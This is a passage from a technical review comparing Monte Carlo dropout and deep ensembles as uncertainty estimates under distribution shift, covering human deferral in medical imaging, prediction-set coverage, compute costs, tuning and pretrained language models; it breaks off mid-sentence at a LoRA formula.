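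Small datasets explain some of the exceptions, including the crash simulations and the energy data, but not the product reviews or the 25,000 driving images. In the clearest reversals, for bumper movements and object positions, the networks did not report a noise level. Calibration therefore depended on the absolute size of the spread of the predictions, and dropout happened to produce a larger or better-sized spread. In both cases, though, dropout's spread responded poorly as the inputs became harder. A single correction factor fitted on held-out data can fix an uncertainty band that is too narrow everywhere, but it cannot make a nearly constant band widen on the cases where the model is wrong.

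## Can either method pick out the cases a human should check?

In deferral, a system decides low-uncertainty cases itself and passes the others to a person. This depends on uncertainty being higher for the cases the model gets wrong. To choose the threshold above which the system defers, a developer runs the model on labelled examples held out from training and finds an uncertainty level with few errors below it.

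A referral curve plots accuracy on the cases the system keeps against the share it passes to a human. If uncertainty were unrelated to error, the curve would be flat, because passing on cases at random doesn't change the average accuracy on the rest. With a perfect ranking, the system would pass on every error before any correct answer, so a model with 90% accuracy would reach 100% after passing on a tenth of the cases.

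Missed errors can increase even when a network refers more cases to a human. In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests a network on 1,000 scans from its own machine. The network's uncertainty is below the threshold for human review on 900 scans, and it is wrong on 3% of those, which leaves 27 unreviewed errors. The hospital then buys a different scanner. Of the next 1,000 scans, 700 fall below the same threshold, and the network is wrong on 20% of those. Higher uncertainty has increased referrals from 100 to 300, but unreviewed errors have also increased, from 27 to 140.

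### Errors near the threshold and errors far below it

Whether the hospital can fix this by moving the threshold depends on where the 140 errors lie. Suppose it lowers the threshold far enough to refer another 200 scans:

| | Most errors just below the old threshold | Errors spread evenly below it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed scans before | 700 | 700 |
| Errors among them | 140 | 140 |
| Unreviewed scans after | 500 | 500 |
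| Errors among them | 10 | 100 |
| Accuracy on unreviewed scans after | 98% | 80% |

In the middle column, uncertainty still ranks the scans well and only the cutoff is out of date. The hospital could reset it using labelled scans from the new machine. In the last column, the network makes many of its errors with very low uncertainty, so a threshold that caught them would also refer nearly every other scan. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, describe wrong but certain predictions as high-risk, because nothing prompts a doctor to look again.

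### Retinal photographs from another country

The most detailed tests of deferral under shift concern diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on photographs from a large American dataset to detect disease of at least moderate severity. They then tested the networks on photographs from India, where the cameras and patients were different. MC dropout used the same trained weights as the single network but averaged 100 stochastic passes, so any difference between the two comes from the passes.

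The table gives accuracy when the system keeps every case and when it refers the most uncertain half to a human. The last two columns, calculated from those accuracies, give the share of errors that fall in the referred half. Random referral would catch 50% of errors.

| Method | US, all kept | US, half referred | India, all kept | India, half referred | Errors caught, US | Errors caught, India |
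|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 56% | 52% |
| MC dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 72% | 63% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 84.3% | 67% | 63% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 87.1% | 74% | 69% |

This is one of the better results for MC dropout, which ranked errors far better than the single network and matched the deep ensemble in India. The best method in both countries combined the two by training several dropout networks and making several passes through each.

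A later study, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), found a much less favorable result on photographs from the same Indian dataset. It used 50-layer networks with about ten times as many parameters. Its ensembles had three members, and its MC dropout used five passes.

| Method | US, all kept | US, half referred | India, all kept | India, half referred | Errors caught, US | Errors caught, India |
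|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 82% | 55% |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 86% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 86% | 70% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87% | 52% |

On American photographs, every method caught more than 80% of its errors by referring half the cases. On photographs from India, MC dropout caught 55%, little better than random referral, while the deep ensemble caught 70%. The ensemble of dropout networks, which had ranked first in 2019, did worst.

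Even the deep ensemble assigned low uncertainty to many of its errors. Its accuracy on the Indian photographs that were not referred fell from 92.4% to 90.1% when Band and colleagues raised the referral rate from 50% to 70%, which left only the 30% with the lowest uncertainty. At the 70% rate, MC dropout's accuracy was 88.2%, barely above its 86.8% on all the Indian photographs.

Band and colleagues also measured AUC, here the chance that a diseased eye receives a higher predicted probability of disease than a healthy one. Referring 70% of cases lowered this from 0.940 to 0.653 for MC dropout and from 0.942 to 0.674 for the ensemble. AUC can fall while accuracy rises, because AUC depends on the mix of cases that remain. If a network calls all 100 remaining eyes diseased and 88 of them are, its accuracy is 88%, but its AUC may be no better than chance.

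A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the AUC before any referral was higher in India than in the United States for every method. Uncertainty was not a reliable general warning either. When Band and colleagues used predictive entropy to tell Indian photographs from American ones, the AUROC was 0.376 for MC dropout and 0.417 for the ensemble. Both values are below 0.5, so the unfamiliar Indian photographs tended to receive lower uncertainty. A clinic using these networks might therefore have had fewer referrals, unlike the invented hospital, where referrals rose.

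When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian photographs to match the American proportions of mild and severe cases, the referral curves improved only slightly, so a different mix of cases did not cause the failure. The failure also affected some methods less than others. One form of variational inference was among the least accurate methods on the American photographs, but on the Indian ones its accuracy rose from 84.1% to 92.1% after half the cases were referred.

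The two benchmarks differ in network size, image processing and number of passes, and neither varied these separately. Five passes may be too few for MC dropout. But the ensemble of dropout networks averaged 15 passes in the later benchmark and ranked errors no better, so the number of passes probably isn't the whole explanation.

### More severe disease than in training

In a second test, Band and colleagues removed all severe cases from the training data, then tested the networks on 3,524 photographs of severe disease. The correct answer was always "diseased", so every error was a missed diagnosis.

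| Method | Accuracy, all kept | Accuracy, half referred | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 87% |
| MC dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 80% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 87.4% | 99.4% | 98% |

MC dropout missed about half as many severe cases as the deep ensemble and flagged nearly all of its own errors. The ensemble was worse than a single network at ranking its own errors. Unlike in the 2019 study, the single network here was trained separately, without dropout, so some of MC dropout's advantage may come from how its network was trained rather than from the stochastic passes.

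The same photographs show why a method can defer the right cases without being good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Predictive entropy separated severe cases from familiar ones worse than guessing under MC dropout (AUROC 0.349) and slightly better than guessing under the ensemble (0.568). Severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so a network can classify it correctly with high confidence. Low uncertainty on those photographs is acceptable as long as uncertainty is higher on the few the network gets wrong.

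### Pathology slides from other scanners

In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on Camelyon17, a set of breast-cancer slides from five Dutch medical centers. They trained 34-layer networks on small image tiles from three centers that used the same make of scanner. The shifted test data came from the other two centers, which used two other makes. The deep ensemble had five members, MC dropout made ten passes, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

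Their score is the area under the referral curve, or the average accuracy over all referral rates. When they ranked tiles by disagreement, measured as mutual information, the results were:

| Method | Familiar scanner | Other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.904 ± 0.129 | 0.951 ± 0.039 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.974 ± 0.002 | 0.958 ± 0.004 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.974 ± 0.003 | 0.969 ± 0.003 |

The ensemble's lead on the other scanners is much smaller than the variation between dropout runs. Since the score cannot exceed 1, a spread of 0.129 around a mean of 0.904 means that at least one dropout run scored far below the mean on the familiar scanner. This variation is itself a problem because a hospital normally trains and deploys one such network, and it would need to check that it had not got a poor one.

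BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, beat the deep ensemble on the other scanners, as did two other substitutes that need less compute. These scores combine accuracy with ranking quality, so the advantage could come from either or both.

How Wang and colleagues calculated disagreement mattered about as much as whether they used dropout or an ensemble. When they measured how far the separate predictions lay from their median, the scores on the other scanners rose to 0.959 for MC dropout and 0.962 for the ensemble, which more than halved the gap between the two methods.

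The ranking of cases can also get worse while average scores stay high. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compared referral curves with the best curve possible at the same overall accuracy, using corrupted photographs and a version of Camelyon17 whose test slides come from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, the curves fell further below the best possible curve, and the cases the system kept were no longer reliably the easy ones.

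### Ultrasound images from another hospital

A study of carotid arteries, which supply blood to the head, measured separately whether uncertainty rises in a new setting and whether it identifies errors there. Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, trained networks to sort ultrasound images into low and high cardiovascular risk. They tested them on 87 images from a Greek hospital and on 780 breast scans, which have nothing to do with the task. These are the AUROCs for what uncertainty could distinguish:

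| Comparison | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from correct answers, familiar images | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Errors from correct answers, other hospital | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Other hospital's images from familiar ones | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Breast scans from familiar images | 0.959 | 0.764 |

Uncertainty rose on the other hospital's images under both methods, but within that hospital it was close to useless for finding errors. Staff could have used it to detect that the setting had changed, but not to decide which patients to re-examine. Roughly the reverse happened with severe retinal disease, where MC dropout ranked errors very well without flagging the images as unfamiliar.

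Sarafi and colleagues conclude that MC dropout is better suited to shifted data. The results on breast scans support this, but those on the other hospital's images barely do, because with only 87 images, values of 0.547 and 0.445 are both compatible with guessing. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the network design, since the ensemble combined three different designs, while dropout applied only to new layers on top of a fourth design whose pretrained weights stayed fixed.

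The labels also changed meaning. In the training data, "high risk" referred to cardiovascular events, either at the start or within three years. At the other hospital, it meant that a patient had symptoms or an artery more than 70% narrowed. An image can look just like the training images and still have a different correct label under the new definition, and disagreement between predictions cannot reveal that.

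### How often do 95% sets contain the truth?

A system can give a person a short list of possible answers instead of passing on the whole case. A 95% prediction set is the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. If a network assigns probabilities of 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03 to four diagnoses, the set contains the first three. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct class, and width is the average number of classes in a set.

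Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, calculated both from the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues collected for their benchmark. The results for corrupted data are averages over all the benchmark's corruptions.

| Images | Measure | Single network | Temperature scaling | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
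| CIFAR-10, clean | Coverage | 96.4% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| | Width | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Coverage | 82.3% | 89.9% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| | Width | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, clean | Coverage | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| | Width | 11 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | Coverage | 85.3% | 88.3% | 85.8% | 92.3% |
| | Width | 81 | 105 | 88 | 105 |

The sets grew under corruption, but not enough to keep including the correct class as often. On ImageNet, MC dropout's sets became more than six times as wide, yet the share that missed the correct class rose from 3.9% to 14.2%, compared with a rise from 3.0% to 7.7% for the ensemble. The ensemble's sets were as wide as those from temperature scaling but contained the correct class more often, so its advantage did not come simply from listing more classes. A list of 105 classes would still be of little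 help to a person checking a case.

On rotated handwritten digits, coverage fell to 55% for MC dropout and 52% for the ensemble, and their prediction sets contained about two digits each. Variational inference reached 71% coverage, but its sets contained nearly five of the ten digits.

Kompa and colleagues tested 95% intervals for regression on nine datasets without shift. On average, these intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time for MC dropout and 63% for an ensemble of 40 networks, although dropout's intervals were over 60% wider than the ensemble's. Linear regression achieved 94% with intervals several times wider still. The dropout and ensemble intervals were bound to be too narrow because, as in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' song experiment, they used only the spread of the predictions.

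### Labels from the new setting

With labelled data from the new setting, a developer can measure the system's accuracy on unreferred cases and judge whether a lower threshold would help. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) separates errors in estimating a threshold, which a larger held-out set reduces, from losses that distribution shift causes. It recommends using confidence bounds when choosing a threshold. These bounds can be wide. If a doctor checks 100 unreferred cases and finds 80 correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

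When the uncertainty ranking itself has failed, the model has to change. Band and colleagues tried a mild version of this, using 733 labelled Indian photographs to help choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate, but not to train the networks. MC dropout's average accuracy over all referral rates in India rose from 88.9% to 90.8%, still well below the 96.8% it had reached on American photographs. The deep ensemble's barely changed, from 91.0% to 90.7%, while one variational ensemble's rose from 80.8% to 94.6%.

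Deferral alone does not supply these labels, because doctors label only the cases the system refers, and errors with low uncertainty are among the cases nobody reviews. A clinic also has to send a random sample of unreferred cases for review. In the invented hospital, reviewing 50 such scans would find one or two errors on average before the scanner changed and about ten afterward.

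## How much of the gap comes from tuning, accuracy and cost?

Few of the comparisons so far treated MC dropout and deep ensembles equally. In some, dropout averaged over ten times as many predictions as the ensemble. In others, nobody tuned the dropout rate, or the ensemble was already more accurate before the data changed. Any of these differences could hide a real gap in how well the methods measure uncertainty, or create a misleading one.

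### Five passes or five members

Ovadia and colleagues list the costs of the methods in their benchmark. Suppose a pass through the whole network costs m and the last layer alone costs d. With k passes or members, MC dropout and a deep ensemble both cost km per prediction, while last-layer dropout costs m + (k − 1)d. The table works this out for k = 5, counting a full pass as 1 and assuming that the last layer takes 1% of the computation:

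| | Single network | Last-layer dropout | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks to train | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sets of weights to store | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Computation per prediction | 1 | 1.04 | 5 | 5 |

MC dropout saves training and storage, but its predictions cost as much as an ensemble's.

A five-member ensemble can also need less than five times as much training as a dropout network, because dropout slows learning. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) trained one wide image network for 400 epochs (passes through the training set) with dropout and 300 without. Five members trained without dropout would need 1,500 epochs, 3.75 times as many as the dropout network.

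The ensemble's extra training compute matters less the more predictions the model makes. Suppose there are 50,000 training images, and training on an image takes three times as much compute as a prediction because it also requires gradients. Training then takes as much compute as 60 million prediction passes for the dropout network and 225 million for the ensemble. Including training, the ensemble uses about 3.5 times as much compute as the dropout network to classify a million images, but only 3% more to classify a billion.

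Dropout passes are independent of each other, as are ensemble members, so either method can run them in parallel. A processor with spare capacity can run MC dropout on five copies of an input at once, each with different units dropped, in little more time than one copy takes. A five-member ensemble also needs memory for five sets of weights, on one processor or several. When the processor is already busy with other inputs, five passes take about five times as long as one under either method.

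### Why the gains flatten

In the 2019 benchmark, dropout made 128 passes per photograph, which took nearly 13 times as much computation as the ensemble's ten members, so too little computation at prediction time did not hold it back. Ovadia and colleagues also varied the number of passes and members on increasingly blurred CIFAR-10 images. For both methods, adding more than about five passes or members brought diminishing improvements in the Brier score.

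A short formula explains this. Let V be the variance of the predicted probabilities between passes, added up over the classes. The expected Brier score with k passes is

Brier(k) = Brier(∞) + V/k

Going from one pass to five therefore gives 80% of the improvement that unlimited passes would give. Ten passes give 90% and 128 give 99%. The formula also applies to ensemble members if V is the variance between training runs.

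A single ensemble member is an ordinary network, but a single stochastic pass of Monte Carlo dropout uses a network with units missing, which usually predicts worse than the same network with every unit on. Some of dropout's gain from averaging over passes therefore only offsets the error added by dropping units.

Five passes may be enough to estimate the mean well but too few to estimate the spread well. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the variance estimated from k passes has a relative standard error of √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% with five passes and 14% with 100. Two inputs with the same true spread could easily get very different scores from five passes each. This noise could have hurt dropout in tests that ranked cases by disagreement, although dropout also trailed a single network at detecting near-OOD images in a benchmark that used 100 passes.

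### Where to drop units, and how many

Comparisons involving MC dropout have used dropout rates from about 0.1 to 0.5. For a linear unit with fixed weights, the variance is proportional to r/(1 − r), where r is the dropout rate, so a rate of 0.5 gives nine times the variance of a rate of 0.1. Training partly adjusts the weights to the rate, but results at such different rates can hardly be treated as results for the same method.

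Researchers also disagree about where to put dropout. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues applied it before every layer except the input. In one of their networks, Ashukha and colleagues used it only before the first two fully connected layers, near the output, because any additional dropout layer made performance worse, whether or not dropout stayed on at prediction time. Using dropout only near the output leaves most of the features fixed from pass to pass, but using it everywhere can reduce accuracy.

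Users of MC dropout can also choose what to drop. According to Ray and Srivastava, earlier researchers attributed the method's poor calibration to too little diversity between passes and tried to increase that diversity by dropping whole blocks, channels or layers.

Tuning normally uses data similar to the training data. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, chose the dropout rate for CIFAR-10 by its log-likelihood on 10,000 clean held-out images. A rate that suits clean images may give too little spread in the predictions on blurred ones, and tuning only on clean images would not reveal this.

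*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much tuning can achieve on familiar data. The researchers used three automatic search methods to choose two dropout rates and the sizes of two hidden layers, and added predictive entropy to the training loss. Their real datasets were 7,135 heart scans, photographs of cats and dogs, and a table of breast-cancer measurements. For the images, the tuned layers took features from pretrained networks as input.

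The searches lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 20 of 21 comparisons with standard MC dropout on these datasets. On the heart scans, with features from DenseNet121, ECE fell from 0.012 to between 0.006 and 0.011. The three searches produced quite different pairs of dropout rates there (0.40 and 0.17, 0.22 and 0.39, and 0.50 and 0.24), so evidently no single pair was essential. Adding entropy to the loss without any search lowered ECE in only four of seven cases, so most of the consistent improvement seems to come from choosing the rates and layer sizes.

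Asgharnezhad and colleagues did not test any of this on shifted data or against an ensemble. They also intend their loss to make wrong predictions uncertain, but the formula they print adds the entropy of every training example, so minimizing it rewards confidence even when the prediction is wrong.

There is less evidence on tuning for a shift. In Band and colleagues' study, choosing settings with labelled Indian retinal photographs improved MC dropout by only about two points. The original tests of concrete dropout did not include shifted inputs.

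### Comparing methods at their best temperature

Some of the apparent difference between methods comes from overconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.99, and model B is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.85. In a two-class problem, A has an NLL of 0.47 and B has 0.42, so B looks better. After temperature scaling lowers A's confidence to 0.90, A's NLL falls to 0.33, which is better than B's.

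Ashukha and colleagues argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after setting every method, including ensembles, to its best temperature. They fitted the temperature on half of the test images and scored the methods on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. They averaged the results over five random splits.

After the correction, much of MC dropout's advantage over a single network disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the single network came close to MC dropout with every design except VGG, an older one. The correction helped deep ensembles in some cases, moving them to first place on CIFAR-100 with two designs. All these results are for familiar images.

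To put the methods on one scale, Ashukha and colleagues asked how large a deep ensemble would have to be to match each one. They call the answer the deep ensemble equivalent:

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which an ensemble of l networks scores at least as well as the method does with k samples

A method's deep ensemble equivalent is the number of networks a deep ensemble would need to match its log-likelihood at the best temperature, interpolated between whole numbers. For example, if one network has a negative log-likelihood of 0.90 and an ensemble of two has 0.84, a method that reaches 0.87 has an equivalent of 1.5. Building the scale took 1,024 separately trained networks for the two CIFAR datasets and 50 for ImageNet.

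MC dropout was in the weakest of three groups, along with variational inference and another method that samples around one trained network. Methods that collect several sets of weights near one solution did significantly better. Apart from deep ensembles, the best methods were those that collect weights from several solutions during one long training run. Many of the methods needed dozens of samples to match an ensemble of a few networks.

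Test-time augmentation, a simpler technique, also competes with dropout for the same amount of computation at prediction time. It averages a network's predictions over several randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image. On ImageNet, a single network with augmentation came close to a plain deep ensemble of the same size. When Ashukha and colleagues combined dropout with augmentation, dropout improved, but only to about the level of a single network with augmentation. For anyone who can run several passes through one network, augmentation is therefore worth considering before dropout, at least for familiar data.

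Under shift, temperature explains less. Ovadia and colleagues recalibrated only the single network, using clean images, and these are the median NLLs on corrupted ones:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 2.837 |
| MC dropout | 0.771 | 3.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.653 | 2.446 |

On CIFAR-10, scaling with one fitted temperature improved on the single network 71% as much as dropout did and 53% as much as the ensemble did. On ImageNet, it improved only 16% as much as the ensemble, and dropout did worse than the single network. Fitting a temperature to the averaged predictions of dropout and of the ensemble separately might narrow the remaining gap between them, but it could not remove the ensemble's advantage in accuracy, because temperature scaling never changes the predicted class.

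### More accurate networks and harder errors

Differences in accuracy also distort tests of how well uncertainty separates errors from correct answers. Ashukha and colleagues consider the AUROC for this separation invalid for comparing models, because each model makes its own mistakes and is therefore scored on a different task.

AUROCs for detecting errors can mislead when networks differ in accuracy. Suppose network A makes ten errors in 100 cases. Five have higher uncertainty than every correct answer, and the other five are scattered at random among the correct answers, so its AUROC is 0.75. Network B makes only the five scattered errors, so its AUROC is 0.5, yet it would leave fewer errors unreviewed than A at any referral rate. Curves of accuracy against the share of cases referred avoid this problem, although they mix accuracy with the quality of the ranking. AUROCs for detecting OOD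 inputs are comparable across models because every model has to separate the same inputs.

This affects the carotid ultrasound study by Sarafi and colleagues. We can't tell from its AUROCs for finding errors which method would leave a doctor with fewer missed cases.

### Could one better network replace the ensemble?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether an ensemble has any advantage under shift over a single network that is equally good on familiar data. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one larger network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10, the familiar data, and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Both also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements on each image was 0.81 on CIFAR-10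 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

A broader test used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. When single networks' accuracy on a shifted set is plotted against their accuracy on familiar images, the points fall near a line. Ensembles fell on the same line, whereas they would have been above it if disagreement between members gave extra protection against shift. Lines fitted separately to ensembles and single networks had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Abe and colleagues also found no extra protection in NLL or Brier score, and none from MC dropout or BatchEnsemble.

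The calibration comparison needed a different measure, based on squared errors, because a network's ECE on familiar images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones. Ensembles also did no better on this measure than single networks with similar calibration on familiar data.

They also examined disagreement directly, using a measure of uncertainty that splits exactly into two parts:

U(p̄) = average U(pᵢ) + variance between members, where U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

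Suppose two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the variance between the members' predictions, summed over the two classes. The averaged prediction's Brier score is also exactly 0.08 lower than the members' average score, whichever class is correct.

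The variance between members' predictions was higher on shifted images, as earlier studies had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images at the same level of individual-member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same. It had risen mainly because each network's predictions became less certain. In an exact Bayesian model, the variance remained higher on shifted data even after a similar adjustment. They therefore advise caution about treating ensemble disagreement as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

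Ovadia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, with and without dropout, to test whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger. Under medium to heavy corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

Both results can be true. Doubling a network's width gives it roughly four times as many weights, still far fewer than the ten-member ensemble had. More importantly, Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble on familiar images, and the 2019 control did not require this. By their line, extra width that improves performance only a little on familiar data should also improve it only a little under shift. They accept that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable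 way to improve performance.

An ensemble can outperform a single network that uses the same amount of memory. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so four networks of half the width need about as much memory as one of full width. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that splitting one network into several independent, thinner ones improves performance once the budget is large enough.

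Accuracy on familiar data probably explains much of the gap between dropout and ensembles under mild, natural shifts, if both methods follow the same line as single networks. The rule does not hold elsewhere. In Zamyatin and colleagues' tests, MC dropout was less accurate than the ensemble on clean photographs but slightly more accurate on heavily corrupted ones. On severe retinal disease it was far more accurate, although the two were nearly equal on familiar photographs. Abe and colleagues used only shifted images from known classes, so their result does not explain why ensembles are usually better at detecting house numbers or other OOD inputs.

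### Cheaper ways to get several predictions

Several methods are designed to provide the diversity of an ensemble without training every member separately. Masksembles uses a small, fixed set of masks, each selecting the units that one member can use. Each member is therefore a fixed part of the network, whereas dropout draws new masks for every pass. The less the masks overlap, the more independent the members are.

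Packed-Ensembles divides the channels of each layer into groups with no connections between them, so one pass computes several thin networks side by side. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs normally has 262,144 connections. Splitting it into four groups reduces that to 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536, which leaves room to widen each group.

Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both, along with BatchEnsemble, using four members for each substitute. The first column below gives the area under the referral curve for pathology slides from other scanners. The other columns give AUROCs for separating familiar images from unfamiliar or damaged ones. All the scores use mutual information to measure disagreement.

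| Method | Slides, other scanners | Corrupted ship photographs | Ships from other collections | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.951 | 0.763 | 0.832 | 0.729 | 0.837 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.958 | 0.882 | 0.915 | 0.782 | 0.885 |
| Masksembles | 0.970 | 0.871 | 0.915 | 0.794 | 0.893 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.969 | 0.889 | 0.935 | 0.756 | 0.868 |
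| BatchEnsemble | 0.969 | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.789 | 0.874 |

MC dropout came last in every column, although it averaged ten predictions, more than any other method. Each substitute was close to or better than the deep ensemble. Masksembles is especially relevant to dropout because it also switches off parts of one network. Its success suggests that masking itself doesn't explain dropout's poor results, and that it helps to train a few fixed members instead of sampling from an enormous number of overlapping ones.

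As on the pathology slides, part of dropout's deficit comes from the measure of disagreement. When distance from a central prediction replaced mutual information, dropout's AUROC on corrupted ships rose to 0.807 and the ensemble's to 0.899, which cut the gap from 0.119 to 0.092. Wang and colleagues designed the study to compare such measures rather than to rank the methods. Their code for the substitutes also came from a different library than the code for dropout and the ensemble, so some of the gap may reflect the implementation.

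A method that stores fewer weights may not use less memory during training. BatchEnsemble was the only method that needed a more powerful processor for the pathology slides, because it used more memory.

An ensemble of several dropout networks takes more computation. Three networks with five passes each need three training runs and 15 passes per prediction. On retinal photographs from India, this combination was the best at ranking errors in the 2019 benchmark and the worst in the 2022 one, so the extra computation is hard to justify from those results.

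Methods that need only one pass would avoid the extra computation at prediction time. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the feature-density method, did well on CIFAR-10 but was less dependable on ImageNet. A newer single-pass method, VOLTA, classifies an image by comparing its features with a learned prototype for each class. Ray and Srivastava report that VOLTA had an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for ten other methods, and an AUROC of 0.802 for OOD detection.

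Those numbers are weak evidence of whether VOLTA is a better method than MC dropout. VOLTA started from the features of an 18-layer network pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, while dropout used a small network trained from scratch on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. VOLTA also received temperature scaling. The ten baselines did not include a standard deep ensemble. A fair test would give dropout and an ensemble the same pretrained features and recalibration as VOLTA.

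## Does the comparison carry over to pretrained and language models?

Most of the networks compared so far were trained from random starting weights. Developers now often start with a model pretrained on a large, general image or text dataset, then fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of their own task. The best-known pretrained models are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

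Pretraining causes problems for both methods. MC dropout relies on training with dropout, but many large models are trained without it. Ensemble members disagree largely because they start from different random weights, but fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model all start from the same weights.

### Dropout in networks trained without it

Dropout reduces overfitting, but a network has little chance to overfit if it sees each training example only once, as is usual when pretraining large language models. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout still helps in this setting by pretraining a BERT model, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which predict the next token. Without dropout, the models predicted held-out text better and scored higher on tests of grammar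 and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of pretraining was also worse than using none. Older language models such as BERT and GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 0.1, but LLaMA's developers do not report using any.

A user can still switch on dropout in a model trained without it, but Gal and Ghahramani's justification for the spread depends on training with dropout. Without that training, the spread depends on which of many equally good solutions the model happened to reach. Suppose every training example for the linear unit has the input (1, 1) and the target 1. With no dropout or weight decay, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) fit equally well, because both pairs sum to 1. Switching on dropout with a keep probability of 0.9 then gives the output a standard deviation of 0.24 for the first pair and 4.5 for the second. Training with dropout would have penalized the second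 pair for its noisy output and moved the weights close to (0.5, 0.5).

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, switched on dropout in a language model trained without it. They randomly dropped 1% of the outputs of its upper layers while it answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. When they instead added a small random number to each output, accuracy was 70.8%. They suggest that dropping an output can remove information the model needs, while a small addition only disturbs it. They did not report how well the spread of predictions under dropout identified wrong answers.

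Monte Carlo dropout can also reduce accuracy in models pretrained with dropout. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 small language models, with 4 million to 355 million parameters, to judge whether answers were true or false. They ran each model 100 times on 200 test examples with a dropout rate of 0.1. Ten of the models were less accurate than with dropout off. The worst case was a version of RoBERTa, whose accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing.

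Caiado and Hahsler describe all ten losses as severe, but the fifth largest was only 4.4 percentage points. With 200 test examples, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. They also averaged the accuracies of the separate passes, whereas MC dropout averages the predictions before choosing an answer, which usually gives higher accuracy. The experiment did not test calibration or distribution shift.

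### Ensembles with one pretrained start

Pretraining a large language model several times is too expensive for most developers, so their ensembles usually share one pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheap. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, called an adapter:

W′ = W + BA

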